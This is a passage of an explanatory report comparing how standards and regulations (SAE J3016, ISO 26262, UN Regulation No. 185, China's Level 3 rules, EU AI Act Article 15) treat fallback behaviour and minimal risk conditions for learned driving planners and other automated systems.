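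A valid split can still leave some hazards unaddressed, because ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and a learned planner that steers into too small a gap may be working exactly as its developers built it. ISO 21448 covers harm from such limitations. Engineers also need to test the fallback in the scenes where the planner does badly, because even very different planners can fail together, as Mosaic's did.

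### What "fallback" means in SAE J3016

SAE J3016 defines the levels of driving automation that most vehicle laws use. It uses "fallback" to mean what happens when the automated system fails or leaves its operating conditions. At Level 3, a person has to be ready to take over as the driver, according to Hogan Lovells' *The road to autonomous vehicles* (2021). At Level 4, the automated system has to perform the fallback without relying on a person.

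J3016 defines a fallback as a task, so it doesn't have to be a separate controller. A Level 4 car could use the same learned planner to drive and to pull over and still meet the definition, although a fault in the planner could impair both.

The fallback can end in a minimal risk condition. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) gives J3016's definition at that time: a condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't be completed. In January 2020, the British standards body BSI used a stronger definition, which required the likelihood of a collision to be "minimised". BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) shows that the June version required only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk.

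The definition also leaves open how good the stopping place has to be. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the condition a car can reach, given the limits of its automated system, from the condition it should reach, given only the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the road. For example, a car whose automated system can brake but can't change lanes can only stop in a live lane, even on a motorway with an empty hard shoulder where it should stop. J3016 defines the condition in the first sense, so a car with a poor fallback can satisfy the definition.

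### The United Nations regulation on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars in two versions, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the EU. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to put it into law.

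The binding version, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put its entry into force about a month away, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

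Under the UN rules, an automated car must drive at least as safely as a competent human driver. The manufacturer argues that its car meets this standard in a safety case, a structured set of claims supported by evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. It must also keep monitoring the cars after it sells them. The drafters relied more on this approach than on strict pass-fail tests, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs.

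Under the UN rules, if a car needs a person to take over and nobody responds, it must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition" (MRC), the UN's term for a minimal risk condition, as AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* summarises the requirement. But the rules "do not specify the process to achieve the MRC or its end state", according to a summary of proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under that guidance, the car would be expected to stop fully with the parking brake on. Examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder and driving to the nearest parking spot. These options carry very different risks.

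SAE pointed out a related gap in April 2026, before the vote, in a proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Manufacturers would have to report a car that failed to reach a minimal risk condition, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. They would probably still have to report an injury like the one in the Cruise accident, but might not have to report a car that kept stopping in front of a fire station.

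GlobalAutoRegs reports that China's mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, requires a Level 3 car to be able to change lanes during a fallback manoeuvre. A car that can only brake in its lane would not meet this requirement. ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) sets test procedures for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. The tests don't cover how the car detects that it needs to stop, so a car could pass them and still start the manoeuvre too late.

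### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk uses include safety components for road traffic management and for the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, as well as systems that dispatch ambulances. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans".

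A backup is therefore optional, and Article 15 sets no test for it. Suppose a water company uses a learned planner to run its pumps and switches to fixed timers if the planner fails. The company could describe the timers as its fail-safe plan, but it would still have to show that the whole system is robust. If the timers could overflow a tank after heavy rain, having them would not be enough. Article 14 separately requires that people be able to stop the system in a safe state, which is harder for a water supply than for a car that can park.

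An amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval laws, but the European Commission must consider its requirements when writing new rules under those laws.

### Which rules require proof, and which cover a whole fleet

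| Rule | What engineers must show about the fallback | Many vehicles failing at once |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | It keeps the aircraft safe wherever the planner is allowed to fly | Not covered |
| ISO 26262 | It meets its assigned rating and is independent of the planner | Not covered |
| SAE J3016 | Nothing, because J3016 only defines terms | Not covered |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | It exists, and the safety case for the whole car holds | Proposed for a later version |
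| EU AI Act, Article 15 | The whole system is robust, with or without a backup | Not mentioned |

F3269 comes closest to requiring proof that the fallback works, because engineers must establish its coverage before flight. ISO 26262 requires strong evidence, but only about malfunctions. Under the UN regulation, the strength of the evidence depends on the manufacturer's safety case and how carefully the authority examines it.

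None of these rules yet addresses what happened in the San Francisco power cut, when waiting Waymo cars were each in a stable, stopped state but together blocked streets. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures to the UN rules, which suggests that the adopted version has none. The United Kingdom raised the possibility of requirements for cars whose expected remote support doesn't arrive. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists both proposals.

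GlobalAutoRegs lists January 2029 as the deadline for the final drafts of the next amendments, though earlier rounds are possible. The US road safety regulator is also updating its guidance and may add chapters on remote assistance, behaviour after a crash and dealing with emergency services. That guidance will be voluntary, and the comment period runs until at least July 2027.

### Performance targets or a required architecture?

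A performance-based rule sets the required result and lets engineers choose the design. The UN regulation is mostly performance-based. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who leads safe autonomy research there, welcomes the regulation's technology neutrality and expects its common requirements to spare developers from conflicting national approaches. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) also prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones.

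The best argument for this approach is that requiring a particular architecture can exclude a safer design. If regulators had required every fallback to be a verified set of fixed rules, they would have excluded Black-Box Simplex, whose safety proof doesn't need a verified fallback.

One argument for prescribing an architecture is that performance is hard to measure. Suppose competent drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million miles. A manufacturer would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars do better. It would also have to start again after any update that changed how the cars drive. Simulation can shorten this testing, but only to the extent that it is realistic. An authority can check much sooner whether a car has a separate monitor and whether the fallback shares sensors with the planner.

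Learned planners strengthen this case. In October 2026 Japan asked the UN group to consider specific requirements for cars in which a single AI model handles everything from sensor input to driving decisions. Japan is concerned that investigators can't easily explain or reproduce such a model's decisions, or find the cause of an accident. Grosvenor and colleagues say that a model's own confidence can't replace an independent check. The United Kingdom has also found that the UN regulation contains requirements without instructions for assessing them, which makes a performance target hard to enforce.

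But when an architecture is required, it is easy to check only that it exists, not that it works. Cruise's taxi had an automatic response to collisions and the British flight-plan system had a backup in a separate room, so both would have passed such a check.

F3269 is a sensible compromise because it names the parts a system must have but lets engineers choose how to build them, and it requires engineers to establish where those parts work. A similar rule for cars could require manufacturers to state the conditions their fallback can handle, show what it shares with the planner, and calculate how many cars could need it at once.
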